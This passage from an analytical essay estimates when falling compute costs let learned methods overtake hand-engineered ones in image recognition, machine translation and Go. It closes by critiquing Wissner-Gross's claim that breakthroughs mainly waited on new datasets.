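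Dropout, by contrast, roughly doubled training time. It switches off a random half of the units in certain layers each time the network processes a training image, so that units don't become dependent on particular others. Without it, the network overfitted badly, learning peculiarities of the training images that did not help with new ones. Hinton and his students introduced dropout only in 2012, so a group that trained a network of this size in 2007 could have paid for the computation and still got a disappointing result.

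The team also reduced overfitting by training the network on shifted and mirrored copies of each image. The CPU prepared these copies while the GPUs trained on the previous batch, so they added almost no training time. Earlier researchers had used similar methods.

Krizhevsky had already written a program called cuda-convnet to train convolutional networks on a GPU, and had used it on CIFAR-10. For ImageNet, he extended it to split one network across two cards that exchanged data only at certain layers. The program had taken him a long time to write, and he later made it freely available to other groups. Before that, a group with the same cards and images would also have needed an unusually skilled programmer.

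### How long the lag was

The graphics cards and the ImageNet contest's images both became available in 2010, and AlexNet won the contest in autumn 2012. The lag was about two years for a group with about $1,000 to spend on cards. Krizhevsky spent a year of that time on adjustments, after Sutskever persuaded him in 2011 to try ImageNet.

A larger budget barely changes this result. With $10,000, a group could have afforded the computing power years earlier but would still have had to wait for the labels. Counting from ImageNet's first release in 2009 instead of the contest adds a year to the interval. So if we treat the labels as free data that somebody else had to provide, image recognition supports the timing claim fairly well.

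The lag looks longer if we measure it from when a group could have paid for everything itself. Mechanical Turk existed from late 2005 and CUDA from 2007. From then on, a laboratory with perhaps $100,000 could have labelled a million images and trained a large network on them. By this measure, there was a hardware overhang of about five years. The delay had two causes that GPU prices don't reflect. Nobody had yet used ReLUs and dropout in a network of this kind, and most researchers did not believe a dataset of this size would help.

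The choice of test matters less. In 2011, DanNet, a convolutional network that Cireşan and colleagues trained on GPUs, won four image-recognition contests. Hsu notes that the contests used smaller datasets and that the wins did not persuade the field. Dating the crossover to DanNet would shorten the lag from two years to about one, and the smaller datasets would also lower the requirement.

There is less evidence that anyone could have predicted the date. DanNet's victories were a strong hint, and Krizhevsky already had good results on CIFAR-10. Sutskever chose ImageNet because he believed that networks would keep improving with more data. His prediction about the method was correct, but it did not include an estimate of how much compute it would take to beat hand-designed features or when that much compute would become affordable. Experienced vision researchers remained unconvinced even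 when Krizhevsky presented the results in October 2012.

Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote in their paper that they expected their results to improve "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets". The contest's winning error rate fell to 6.7% in 2014, 3.57% in 2015 and 2.25% in 2017. But the training set was the same in 2014 as in 2012, and the later winners had redesigned the network, so waiting accounted for only part of the improvement.

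## Did machine translation change when its training runs became affordable?

Neural networks took over machine translation between 2014 and 2016, but the systems they replaced also learned from data. The earliest translation programs followed rules that linguists wrote. *The Ecological Footprint of Neural Machine Translation Systems* (2022) notes that these programs needed little computing power but depended heavily on the linguists' skill. Statistical systems, which learned from large collections of translated text, then did better than these programs wherever there was enough text on the right subject. Neural networks later reduced how much of the system people had to design.

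### From phrase tables to networks

The main statistical method was phrase-based translation. It learns from a parallel corpus, a collection of sentences paired with their translations. One program matches the words in each pair. Another uses these links to build a phrase table, which lists possible translations of each short phrase and their probabilities. A language model, fitted to text in the target language, estimates how natural a string of words is. A decoder then searches for the combination of phrases that scores best. The probabilities come from data, but people design each part separately and decide how the parts fit together. Translation therefore tests whether cheap computing favours methods with less human design, a narrower question than whether it favours learning.

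Sutskever, Vinyals and Le (2014) replaced all these parts with one large network in *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*. Half of the network converts the source sentence, one word at a time, into a list of 8,000 numbers. The other half predicts the translation from that list, also one word at a time. Training adjusts both halves together so that the network assigns a higher probability to the human translation.

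This design squeezes every sentence into a list of the same length, which is a problem for long sentences. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, instead kept a separate vector, hⱼ, for each source word and its surroundings. Before producing the i-th word of the translation, their network gives each source word a weight αᵢⱼ and computes

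cᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼhⱼ.

The weights are positive and add up to 1, so cᵢ is an average weighted towards the most relevant source words. This mechanism is called attention. To translate "the man" as "l'homme", for example, the network has to use "man" to choose the right form of "the". It learns the weights along with its other parameters, without labels showing which words correspond.

Researchers usually score translations with BLEU, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how many sequences of one to four words a machine's translation shares with a human one. Small differences in BLEU can come from the scoring procedure alone. The best English–French entry in the 2014 contest at WMT, the field's yearly workshop, scores 37.0 if one program splits the text into words and 35.8 under the contest's own procedure. The scores below use the first method.

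### What the runs cost

Bahdanau and colleagues trained their best network for 252 hours on one GPU. Sutskever and colleagues trained each network for about ten days on a machine with eight GPUs, and got their best score by averaging the predictions of five networks. *Addressing the Rare Word Problem in Neural Machine Translation* (Luong, Sutskever and colleagues, 2014) describes a combination of eight networks, each trained for 10 to 14 days on eight GPUs. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (Wu, Schuster and colleagues, 2016) reports that training one network on the contest's English–French data took about six days on 96 GPUs.

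None of these papers gives a price, so the table assumes $1 per GPU-hour. Owning the GPUs costs much less if they stay busy. A $1,000 GPU that runs constantly for three years costs about four cents an hour.

| System | GPU-hours | Cost at $1 an hour | BLEU, English–French |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attention, one network (2014) | 252 | $250 | 28.5 |
| Sequence-to-sequence, one network (2014) | 1,920 | $1,900 | 30.6 |
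| Sequence-to-sequence, five networks (2014) | 9,600 | $9,600 | 34.8 |
| Sequence-to-sequence with rare-word dictionary, eight networks (2014) | 15,400–21,500 | $15,000–$22,000 | 37.5 |
| Google, one network (2016) | 13,800 | $14,000 | 39.0 |

GPU-hours are a rough measure, because the cards differed and some of their time was wasted. Sutskever and colleagues' program processed 1,700 words a second on one GPU and 6,300 on eight, so eight times the hardware made it only 3.7 times as fast. A group with one card could have trained the same network in about 33 days, or 800 GPU-hours, and all five networks in five and a half months.

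The arithmetic itself can be estimated from the size of the network. Reading a source word uses 32 million weights. Producing a word uses another 32 million, plus 80 million to score the 80,000 words that might come next. Each weight takes about six operations per word during training. The data contained 304 million English words and 348 million French ones, and the network went through them 7.5 times:

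6 × (32 × 10⁶ × 304 × 10⁶ + 112 × 10⁶ × 348 × 10⁶) × 7.5 ≈ 2.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP.

That is about five times as much as AlexNet took, or 24 times as much for all five networks together. More than half of the computation went into scoring the 80,000 candidate words. *On Using Very Large Target Vocabulary for Neural Machine Translation* (Jean, Cho and colleagues, 2014) presented a way to train with a sample of the vocabulary at each step, which allowed a far larger vocabulary without adding computation to training.

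### Three dates for the crossover

The first competitive results appeared in September 2014. Sutskever and colleagues' five networks together scored 34.8, against 33.3 for a phrase-based baseline, but the best contest entry scored more than two points higher. A single network scored below the baseline. Bahdanau and colleagues' network beat a phrase-based system only on sentences without unknown words, by 36.2 to 35.6. On all sentences it scored almost five points lower, partly because its vocabulary was limited to 30,000 words in each language.

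In October 2014, Luong and colleagues beat the best contest entry by 37.5 to 37.0. They trained their networks to mark which source word each unknown word came from, and a separate program then looked that word up in a dictionary. Without this step, the networks scored 35.6, below the contest entry. The dictionary came from a word-alignment program of the kind that phrase-based systems use, so the narrow win still relied on part of the older method. The comparison also covered only one pair of languages, on a test set from a contest that had already finished. Luong and colleagues report that Jean and colleagues, at the Université de Montréal, reached 37.2 with eight networks, so a university group could pass the best contest entry almost as soon as Google.

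*Edinburgh Neural Machine Translation Systems for WMT 16* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2016) reports that human judges ranked Edinburgh's neural systems first or joint first in five of the eight translation directions they entered at the 2016 WMT contest. In seven of the eight, they were the best or joint best of the systems that used only the contest's data.

Their budget was evidently small. They wanted to combine separately trained networks but lacked the resources, so they combined versions saved during a single run. For English to Czech, the initial training took about three weeks, and further training on extra data would have added just over a week at the same speed. The extra data came from back-translation, in which a program translates ordinary Czech text into English to create new sentence pairs. At the speed they report for one GPU, translating 8.2 million sentences would take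 41 days. They also trained a second network that produced sentences from right to left. If each training run used one GPU, which the paper does not specify, the whole Czech system took about 2,400 GPU-hours, or $2,400 at the assumed rate, much less than it had cost to reach the winning score of 2014.

In September 2016, Google described its neural system as a replacement for its phrase-based service. *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (Koehn and Knowles, 2017) also lists the translation company Systran and the World Intellectual Property Organization as early adopters. Google's human raters scored translations from 0 to 6. From English to Spanish, the phrase-based system averaged 4.89, the neural one 5.43 and human translators 5.50. Google claimed to have cut translation errors by 60%, meaning that the neural system closed about 60% of the gap between the phrase-based system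 and human translators. The raters saw isolated sentences from news sites and Wikipedia, which are easier to translate than whole documents.

This service needed more than the 13,800 GPU-hours in the table. Google's own corpora were 100 to 1,000 times larger than the contest's, and it trained for more steps on them, but Wu and colleagues do not say how long that took. A public service also has to pay for every translation. Google's TPUs translated about 6,000 test sentences in 384 seconds, compared with 1,322 on ordinary processors and 3,028 on a GPU. Other organisations may not have needed special chips. Junczys-Dowmunt, Dwojak and Hoang (2016), in *Is Neural Machine Translation Ready for Deployment?*, compared the two methods in 30 translation directions and concluded that neural systems were already fast enough for production.

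### How long the lag was

The lag depends heavily on which event counts as the crossover. Suppose a research group has $10,000 for graphics cards, a card cost $1,000 in the year of each run, and prices halve every 2.46 years, the middle rate in the AlexNet estimates. The group could first have afforded the eight cards used for the 2014 results at the end of 2013. The lag from that date is less than a year to Luong and colleagues' paper, about two and a half years to the 2016 contest, and slightly longer to Google's announcement.

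But the systems that won in 2014 and 2016 needed different hardware. A group with three cards could have built Edinburgh's English-to-Czech system in about five weeks. The next table therefore uses a separate threshold for each crossover.

| Crossover | Date | Cards | When they first cost $10,000 | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paper that beats the best contest entry | October 2014 | 8 | end of 2013 | under 1 year |
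| Contest wins in several languages | mid-2016 | 3 | early 2012 | about 4 years |
| Google's system, trained on contest data | September 2016 | 96 | 2024 | about −8 years |

The last lag is negative because Google could spend far more than $10,000. For a company with $100,000, the lag would have been a few months. These dates also depend on the assumed price of a card. If cards cost $2,000, every threshold would fall 2.46 years later, and even the 2014 result would come before a research group could have afforded it.

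The four-year lag is probably too long, because it is calculated as if a group in 2012 could have used the methods of 2016. Attention dates from 2014, and the Edinburgh group's use of back-translation and its techniques for handling rare words came later. The timing claim fits the 2014 crossover best, although the uncertainty about prices is larger than the lag.

### How much translated text a network needs

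Koehn and Knowles measured how much parallel text a neural system needed to overtake a phrase-based one. They took 386 million English words with Spanish translations and trained both kinds of system on 1/1,024 of the text, then kept doubling the share until they used all of it.

| English words of parallel text | Neural BLEU | Phrase-based BLEU |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4 million | 1.6 | 16.4 |
| 24.1 million | 25.7 | 24.7 |
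| 385.7 million | 31.1 | 28.4 |

Across the whole range, each doubling of the data added about 1.2 points to the phrase-based score and about 3 to the neural one. Koehn and Knowles put the point where the neural system overtook the phrase-based one at about 15 million words, between their measurements at 12 and 24 million. With the least data, the neural system wrote fluent Spanish unrelated to the source. It translated a headline about a Republican strategy against Obama's re-election as a phrase about a coordinating body and self-determination.

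The phrase-based system could also use text in Spanish alone, which is much easier to find than translations. With all the parallel text and a language model trained on two billion words of Spanish, it scored 30.4, 0.7 points behind the network. The network therefore needed far more than 15 million words of parallel text to beat the older method when that method could also use Spanish-only text.

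Two years later, Sennrich and Zhang (2019), in *Revisiting Low-Resource Neural Machine Translation*, argued that networks had done badly on small corpora because researchers used settings meant for large ones. They trained German–English systems on transcripts of TED talks, using between 100,000 and 3.2 million English words. At 100,000 words, a phrase-based system scored 15.9, while a network with settings close to Koehn and Knowles' scored zero. Sennrich and Zhang then changed the network step by step:

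| Change, added to those above it | BLEU at 100,000 words |
| --- | --- |
| Original settings | 0.0 |
| Newer network design and training methods | 7.2 |
| Vocabulary of 2,000 word pieces instead of 14,000 | 12.1 |
| Smaller training batches | 12.4 |
| Stronger dropout, including the removal of random words | 15.9 |
| Other tuning | 16.6 |

The tuned network scored higher than the phrase-based system at every corpus size tested. It also scored higher in Korean-to-English translation, with about 90,000 sentence pairs, by 10.4 to 6.6.

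These experiments lowered the crossing point from about 15 million words to 100,000 or fewer, a factor of at least 150. That factor is approximate because the two studies used different languages and subjects. Sennrich and Zhang also gave the phrase-based system no extra text for its language model, and a score of 16.6 still indicates a poor translation. Even so, a group that had to commission its own corpus could have afforded only the smaller amount. At ten cents a word, translating 15 million words costs $1.5 million, while translating 100,000 costs $10,000.

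The amount of data neural translation needs therefore depends on the methods available at the time, and researchers can lower it without collecting more translated text. The Edinburgh group had already done this for Romanian in 2016, with only 600,000 sentence pairs. Its plain network scored 19.2 from English to Romanian, but dropout and back-translation raised the score to 28.1, and the system tied for first place.

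The steep learning curves would also have misled a forecaster. Someone who compared the two methods on a million words in 2005 would have found the network far behind and had little reason to expect that more text would put it ahead.

### Text came before computing power

Enough parallel text for the 2014 experiments had existed for years. Philipp Koehn described Europarl, a corpus of European Parliament proceedings, in a 2005 paper, which *Character-based Neural Machine Translation* (2015) cites. By 2014 Europarl had 61 million words for English and French, according to Bahdanau and colleagues, about four times the 15-million-word crossing. United Nations documents supplied another 421 million words and web pages 363 million. Parliaments and international bodies had paid for much of this translation for their own purposes, so researchers got it for free. Bahdanau's and Sutskever's groups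 both trained on a selection of 348 million words from the 850 million available.

Of the two inputs that money could buy, computing power was the last to become available for machine translation, whereas for image recognition it was labels. Researchers had tried neural translation as early as 1997, but they lacked both large parallel corpora and powerful enough computers, according to *On the Integration of Linguistic Features into Statistical and Neural Machine Translation* (2020). *A Survey of Deep Learning Techniques for Neural Machine Translation* (2020) also attributes the years of neglect that followed to hardware limits and poor early results. By 2005 the text was available, but at the middle price trend, the computing power of the eight graphics cards used in 2014 would have cost about $125,000, and CUDA would not be released for another two years.

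Some of the ideas came later still. Sutskever and colleagues raised a single network's score from 25.9 to 30.6 just by feeding it each source sentence backwards, which put the first words of the sentence closer to the first words of its translation. This took no extra computing power and added more points than averaging five networks did. A group that bought the same machine at the end of 2013 without knowing about this trick or Luong and colleagues' dictionary would probably have scored lower than the best phrase-based system.

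Cheaper computing may have helped researchers find these tricks, as Moravec's aviation argument predicts. Training one of Sutskever and colleagues' networks on $1,000 worth of hardware would have taken about 17 months in 2005 and about a month in 2014. Researchers in 2005 could have experimented on smaller networks, but they could not have known whether the results would hold for large ones.

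## What did it cost to reach professional strength at Go?

In October 2015 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat the European Go champion, Fan Hui, by five games to nil. Five months later an improved version beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one. A company paid for both results, so Go shows how much earlier machine learning can overtake hand-built methods when the budget is large.

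In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and each tries to surround more of the board than the other. *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go* (Clark and Storkey, 2014) gives two reasons why Go was harder for computers than chess. A player usually has hundreds of legal moves, compared with about fifty in chess, and counting the stones is a poor guide to who is winning.

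### Search with hand-made patterns

Before AlphaGo, the best programs used Monte Carlo tree search, which judges a position by playing it out many times. In each playout, the program follows moves that have often won in earlier playouts or that it has rarely tried. When it reaches a position it has not seen before, it finishes the game with quick, partly random moves and sees who wins. It then updates the win rate of every move along the way. After thousands of playouts, it makes the move it has tried most.

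Random moves poorly imitate real play, so programmers added patterns, such as arrangements of stones around a point, to favour sensible moves. CrazyStone, one of the strongest programs, collected common patterns from expert games and fitted a weight to each. CrazyStone still counts as an engineered method because people designed the kinds of pattern it used.

These programs played like strong amateurs, but their progress stalled below professional strength, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026). Maddison, Huang and colleagues write in *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2014) that most recent gains had come from adding more Go knowledge, which many researchers considered the main bottleneck. Go therefore seemed to be one of the fields Hanson had described to Moravec, which people thought lacked knowledge rather than computing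 power.

### The networks of 2014

In December 2014 two groups showed that a network could learn much of this knowledge from records of human games. Each trained a convolutional network to predict an expert's next move, then used it to play by choosing the move with the highest predicted probability, without looking ahead.

| | Clark and Storkey | Maddison and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Layers | 8 | 12 |
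| Hardware | 1 gaming GPU, about 4 days | 50 GPUs |
| Positions used for training | 14.7 million | 27.4 million |
| Expert moves predicted | 41–44% | 55% |
| Wins against GNU Go, an older program without Monte Carlo search | 85–91% | 97% |
| Wins against Fuego, a Monte Carlo program, at 10 seconds a move | 12–14% | 33% |

The last row slightly overstates the smaller network's relative strength, because Maddison and colleagues ran Fuego on a faster processor. Clark and Storkey estimated that their network played at about 4 to 5 kyu, a rank that usually takes a person years of study to reach but is well below that of the strongest amateurs.

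Their training run took about 96 GPU-hours, or roughly $100 at the $1 an hour assumed for translation. The larger network has 630 million connections. At six operations per connection, as in the translation estimate, 25 passes through the data would take

6 × 630 × 10⁶ × 27.4 × 10⁶ × 25 ≈ 2.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP,

or slightly more than one of Sutskever and colleagues' translation networks. Maddison and colleagues trained 50 copies in parallel, however, and if each copy made 25 passes of its own, the total was fifty times higher.

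A group could have afforded the smaller run much earlier. At the middle price trend, a 2008 GPU of the same price would have taken about three weeks instead of four days. That year Sutskever and Vinod Nair trained a convolutional network on expert games, but it had only one hidden layer and could not play at any reasonable level. Clark and Storkey found that ReLUs worked only slightly better than tanh for Go, so the lack of ReLUs does not explain the delay. Maddison and colleagues cite AlexNet and its successors as a reason to expect deep networks to work on Go. The crossover in image recognition may have done more to prompt these experiments than any fall in prices between 2008 and 2014.

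Neither network could beat the best search programs on its own, but a network could help such a program search. Maddison and colleagues added theirs to a Monte Carlo program that ran 100,000 playouts per move, and the combination beat the network alone in 87% of games. Pachi, a strong Monte Carlo program, had beaten the network alone in 89% of games with the same number of playouts. By that indirect comparison, the combination was about as strong as Pachi.

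Ten months before AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, Clark and Storkey called this combination the obvious next step and predicted that larger networks would play better. They were right on both points, but they did not estimate how much computing professional strength would require. Feng-hsiung Hsu, a designer of Deep Blue, had forecast in 2007 that brute-force search would beat the best players within ten years, but the evidence from 2014 did not support his forecast.

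### What AlphaGo added

AlphaGo combined Monte Carlo search with two kinds of network. A policy network gives each legal move a probability, which helps the search ignore bad moves. A value network estimates who will win from a position, which makes the search rely less on random playouts. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) trained the networks on 50 GPUs in three stages, as they report in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*.

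DeepMind first spent about three weeks training AlphaGo's policy network to predict the moves of strong amateurs, and it predicted 57% of them correctly. The network then played over a million games against earlier versions of itself in one day, and training made it more likely to choose moves that led to wins. The improved network beat the original in 80% of games. Without any search, it also beat the Go program Pachi in 85% of games.

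Training the value network took another week. When the team trained it on human games, it memorised their results, because positions in one game are similar and share the same winner. They solved this by having the policy network play 30 million new games and taking one position from each.

During matches, AlphaGo's search used the policy network trained on human games, because it suggested a wider range of moves than the version improved by self-play. To judge a new position, AlphaGo averaged the value network's estimate with the result of one quick playout. A simple move predictor chose the moves in these playouts. It matched human experts' moves only 24% of the time but ran about a thousand times faster than the policy network.

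The three stages together took 29 days on 50 GPUs, or

29 × 24 × 50 = 34,800 GPU-hours.

At $1 per GPU-hour, that is about $35,000. This may not include generating the 30 million games for the value network. At the speed of the self-play stage, those games would have taken the same GPUs another 23 days, raising the total to about 63,000 GPU-hours, or $63,000.

The human data for AlphaGo were free. They consisted of 29.4 million positions from about 160,000 games on the KGS Go server, which Maddison and colleagues had already used. People had played these games for their own enjoyment. Labelling that many positions at five cents each, the example rate used earlier, would have cost about $1.5 million. Researchers had trained move predictors on professional games by 2003 and on KGS games by 2013, so a lack of data did not delay AlphaGo.

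### What the TPUs did

AlphaGo reached professional strength without Google's TPUs. The version that beat the professional Fan Hui ran on 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs. TPUs ran the networks in the later match against Lee Sedol, which let the program evaluate more positions in its thinking time. That probably helped, but the networks had also improved since the Fan Hui match, so the result does not show how much the chips contributed.

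AlphaGo did not need all 176 GPUs to overtake hand-built programs. On one machine with eight GPUs, it won 99.8% of its games against other Go programs, and Silver and colleagues rated it about level with Fan Hui. A version without the value network was still stronger than the best of those programs.

TPUs mattered more to AlphaGo's successors, which learned without human games. AlphaGo Zero, in 2017, started by playing randomly and used one network to suggest moves and estimate the winner. A search usually finds better moves than the network would suggest alone, so the network learned to imitate the search's choices. Each round of training gave the next search a better network.

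AlphaZero, the more general version, also beat the leading chess and shogi programs. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports using 5,000 first-generation TPUs to play the training games and 64 second-generation TPUs to train the network. The first-generation chips could run networks but not train them, and running them is most of the computation in this kind of learning. AlphaZero played 21 million games of Go with 800 simulations per move. If a game lasts 200 moves, that makes 3.4 trillion network evaluations. Training used 2.9 billion positions, and learning from a position takes about three times as much computation as evaluating one, so playing the games took roughly 400 times as much computation as learning from them.

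### From 2,000 GPUs to 27

Other groups soon rebuilt these programs. Facebook released ELF OpenGo, which trained on 2,000 V100s, Nvidia's data-centre GPUs of the time. According to *Mobile Networks for Computer Go* (2020), ELF OpenGo beat professional players. Leela Zero relied on volunteers who donated GPU time over several years. KataGo, by David Wu of the trading firm Jane Street, trained on 27 GPUs and surpassed ELF's final network, winning 239 of 400 games when both programs used 1,600 playouts per move (Wu, *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, 2019).

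The table compares the cost of the final training runs. The range of $1 to $3 per chip-hour is an assumption, partly because V100s were more expensive than gaming cards. For TPUs, the price is notional because Google did not rent out the first generation.

| System | Hardware and time | Chip-hours | Cost at $1–$3 an hour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clark and Storkey (2014) | 1 GPU, 4 days | 96 | $100–$300 |
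| AlphaGo (2015) | 50 GPUs, 29 days | 34,800 | $35,000–$104,000 |
| AlphaZero (2017) | 5,000 TPUs, 34 hours | 170,000 | $170,000–$510,000 |
| ELF OpenGo | 2,000 GPUs, 13–14 days | 648,000 | $650,000–$1.9 million |
| KataGo (2019) | about 27 GPUs, 19 days | 12,300 | $12,000–$37,000 |

AlphaZero's compute total depends on which run we count. Wu gives 41 TPU-years, or about 360,000 TPU-hours, for the longer run that DeepMind published later. The chips also differ in speed, so these totals don't show how much computation each system did. The fiftyfold difference between KataGo and ELF is the most reliable comparison in the table because both used the same kind of GPU.

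Wu tested what each of his main changes contributed by removing it from a two-day training run and measuring how much longer the program took to reach the same strength.

| Change | Speed-up |
| --- | --- |
| Search thoroughly on some moves and briefly on others | 1.37 times |
| Force the search to try unlikely moves, then remove the bad ones from the training data | 1.25 times |
| Give parts of the network a summary of the whole board | 1.60 times |
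| Predict the opponent's reply as well as the next move | 1.30 times |
| Predict the final score and who will own each point | 1.65 times |
| Add features and rules specific to Go | 1.55 times |

Varying how much KataGo searches on each move helps because each game gives the network many moves to learn from but only one result. The network needs thorough searches to learn good moves and many finished games to learn to predict the winner. At first, KataGo used 600 playouts on a quarter of its moves and 100 on the rest, an average of 225. It learned moves only from the 600-playout searches, and it could finish about 2.7 times as many games as with 600 playouts on every move.

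A network learns more from each game if it also has to predict who will own each point. A player who misjudges one corner may lose the whole game, but the result alone does not show where the mistake was. When the network predicts the owner of every point, its largest errors will be in that corner, and training can correct them directly.

The six factors multiply to a speed-up of about nine. The four general ones contribute a factor of 3.6 and the two specific to Go contribute 2.6, so hand-built knowledge still saved a good deal of computation. Wu thinks nine is too low, because several changes helped more as training went on, and he attributes some of the remaining difference to software. KataGo also began with small networks. By his measure, one evaluation by its first network took about a twenty-fourth as much computation as one by its last.

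*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports that KataGo's later, stronger networks had taken more than 15,000 GPU-days to train, about 30 times as many as the 19-day run.

### The match, the training run and the project

AlphaGo needed more GPUs to play Fan Hui than to train, but for much less time. Renting 176 GPUs at $1 an hour would cost about $700 for a four-hour game, or 2% of the cost of the final training run, not counting the CPUs. Buying them at $1,000 each would cost $176,000. A group that wanted professional strength only for a match could have rented them, or settled for the version that ran on a single machine with eight GPUs.

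The hardware needed for play shrank quickly, and by 2017 AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero each needed only one machine with four TPUs. Trained networks also became free. *Learning to Play* (2026) lists PhoenixGo, a strong program for which the Chinese company Tencent released a trained network, and Wu published KataGo's. A group that only wanted a strong program no longer had to train one.

The whole project cost far more than the final run. The AlphaGo paper has 20 authors. If we guess that each spent six months on the project, at the $100,000 a year that Moravec assumed for a researcher, their time cost $1 million, almost 30 times as much as the final run. DeepMind also had to pay for experiments, including at least one failed attempt, which trained the value network on human games. The 2014 networks were part of the same line of work. If we also guess that all the experiments together took ten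 times as much computing as the final run, they cost another $350,000.

### When an academic group could have done it

The estimates below show how long training would have taken a laboratory on different budgets, at $1,000 per GPU in 2015. They use the 34,800 GPU-hours of the three training stages and assume the work divides perfectly among the GPUs.

| Budget for GPUs | GPUs | One final run | Ten times as much computing |
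| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $10,000 | 10 | 5 months | 4 years |
| $50,000 | 50 | 1 month | 10 months |
| $500,000 | 500 | 3 days | 1 month |

A university group with $10,000 could therefore have repeated the final run in 2016, after DeepMind published its method. If it also had to generate the 30 million games, it might have needed nine months instead of five. But it could hardly have developed the method on its own, because a comparable set of experiments would have taken four years. The group would have had to wait for GPU prices to fall by a factor of five before it could train AlphaGo's networks in a month, as DeepMind did. At the middle price trend, that would have happened in 2021, about six years after the match with Fan Hui.

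Better algorithms arrived sooner. In 2019 KataGo became stronger than the 2015 AlphaGo with about a third of the GPU-hours, though on faster GPUs. KataGo's developer, David Wu, did not work at a university, but a well-funded academic laboratory could have afforded the computing he used. By this measure, such a laboratory was about four years behind DeepMind. A group with only $10,000 was somewhat further behind, since renting the hardware for KataGo's final run would have cost $12,000 to $37,000.

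Google could easily have afforded the computing power to train AlphaGo about eight years before the crossover. The equivalent of AlphaGo's 50 training GPUs would have cost about $500,000 at the end of 2007, soon after CUDA made GPUs practical for this work, and the game records were already available. Money let DeepMind reach professional strength years before a small laboratory could have, but the price of computing does not explain why no large company did so earlier.

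## Was data or compute the last thing missing?

A lack of data may explain why a learned method wins only years after the computing power it needed became affordable. In *Datasets Over Algorithms* (Edge, 2016), the physicist and computer scientist Alexander Wissner-Gross suggested that many major AI breakthroughs were held up by a lack of good training data, not of better algorithms. He listed six breakthroughs and how old the main algorithm and main dataset were at the time of each.

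| Breakthrough | Algorithm and its age | Dataset and its age |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1994: human-level recognition of spontaneous speech | hidden Markov model, 10 years | spoken *Wall Street Journal* articles and other texts, 3 years |
| 1997: Deep Blue beats Garry Kasparov at chess | NegaScout search, 14 years | 700,000 grandmaster games, 6 years |
| 2005: Google translates Arabic and Chinese into English | statistical translation, 17 years | 1.8 trillion words and symbols from web and news pages, under 1 year |
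| 2011: IBM's Watson wins the quiz show *Jeopardy!* | mixture of experts, 20 years | 8.6 million documents from Wikipedia and similar sites, 1 year |
| 2014: GoogLeNet comes close to human performance at classifying objects | convolutional network, 25 years | ImageNet, 4 years |
| 2015: a DeepMind program matches people at 29 Atari games | Q-learning, 23 years | Arcade Learning Environment, 2 years |
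| Mean | 18.2 years | 2.7 years |

Wissner-Gross concluded that useful algorithms may often be published before anyone collects the data needed to show what they can do. He thought prioritizing datasets might bring breakthroughs about ten times faster than working on algorithms alone.

### What the averages leave out

The list has no column for computing power. A short gap between a dataset and a breakthrough suggests that data was the last thing missing only if nothing else the breakthrough needed arrived equally late. The graphics cards that trained AlexNet went on sale in 2010, the same year as the first ImageNet contest, so compute would have looked just as recent as data.

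Wissner-Gross also dated algorithms and datasets by different rules. He dated each algorithm from its first version, even though most of the winning systems used a later variant, but he dated some datasets from their latest version. Watson's documents, which included Wikipedia, count as one year old because of an update in 2010. Counting from Wikipedia's opening in 2001 would raise the average age of the datasets from 2.7 years to 4.2. Dating the algorithms from the winning variants would make them much younger. GoogLeNet's particular design, for example, was new in 2014.

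Two of the entries are doubtful. Deep Blue chose its moves mainly by searching on custom chips, using a formula that people had designed, and the grandmaster games helped it mostly in the opening. The Arcade Learning Environment is a simulator, not a collection of examples. A program that learns from it generates its own data by playing, so the amount of data depends on how much computing is available. But these entries don't explain the gap, because the averages without them are still 18 years and 2 years.

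The speech entry has a different problem, because the *Wall Street Journal* recordings are mostly of people reading aloud, which is easier to transcribe than conversation. In 2011, a strong recogniser of the older kind got about 27% of the words wrong in a standard test on telephone calls, so computers are unlikely to have matched people at transcribing spontaneous speech in 1994.

A more basic problem is that a breakthrough would probably come soon after a new dataset even if datasets had no effect. Suppose a field gets a new dataset every five years and breakthroughs come at random. The average breakthrough would then come two and a half years after the latest dataset, which is close to Wissner-Gross's figure of 2.7.

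### Datasets that led nowhere

A control group of datasets without breakthroughs would help separate cause from coincidence. Suppose a researcher followed 100 large datasets and found that five led to a breakthrough within three years. A list of successes would show only those five, all with short gaps between dataset and breakthrough. If 5% of comparable fields without a new dataset also had a breakthrough in the same period, the datasets would have made no visible difference. If only 1% did, Wissner-Gross would have a good case.

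Souza and colleagues describe two image datasets that came before ImageNet. Caltech-101, from 2003, had about 50 pictures in most of its categories. The 80 Million Tiny Images dataset, from 2006, was far larger than ImageNet, but its creators had collected the pictures automatically from search engines and the labels were unreliable. Machine learning did not overtake hand-built methods with either one. The comparison with ImageNet suggests that a dataset needs both many examples and trustworthy labels, though AlexNet also had better hardware and methods than anyone had in 2006.

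The same study gives a rough idea of how many datasets never become important. It found 264 labelled datasets in 37,242 publications on related tasks. Four of them, ImageNet, MNIST, COCO and CIFAR-10, account for 63% of the publications, and the top 15 account for 82%. The other 249 average about 27 publications each. Even these 249 are relatively successful, because researchers listed them on a well-known website and mentioned them in print.

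Datasets can also result from progress, because people build them when they think success is near. Geoffrey Hinton's group had CIFAR-10 labelled because it already had networks it wanted to train on natural images. Yoshua Bengio, another neural-network researcher, recalled that his students "were hungry for that". Google collected its translation text in the year of its result, so the gap between data and result may be little more than the length of the project. ImageNet is better evidence for Wissner-Gross, because Fei-Fei Li started it when few of her colleagues thought such a large dataset worthwhile.

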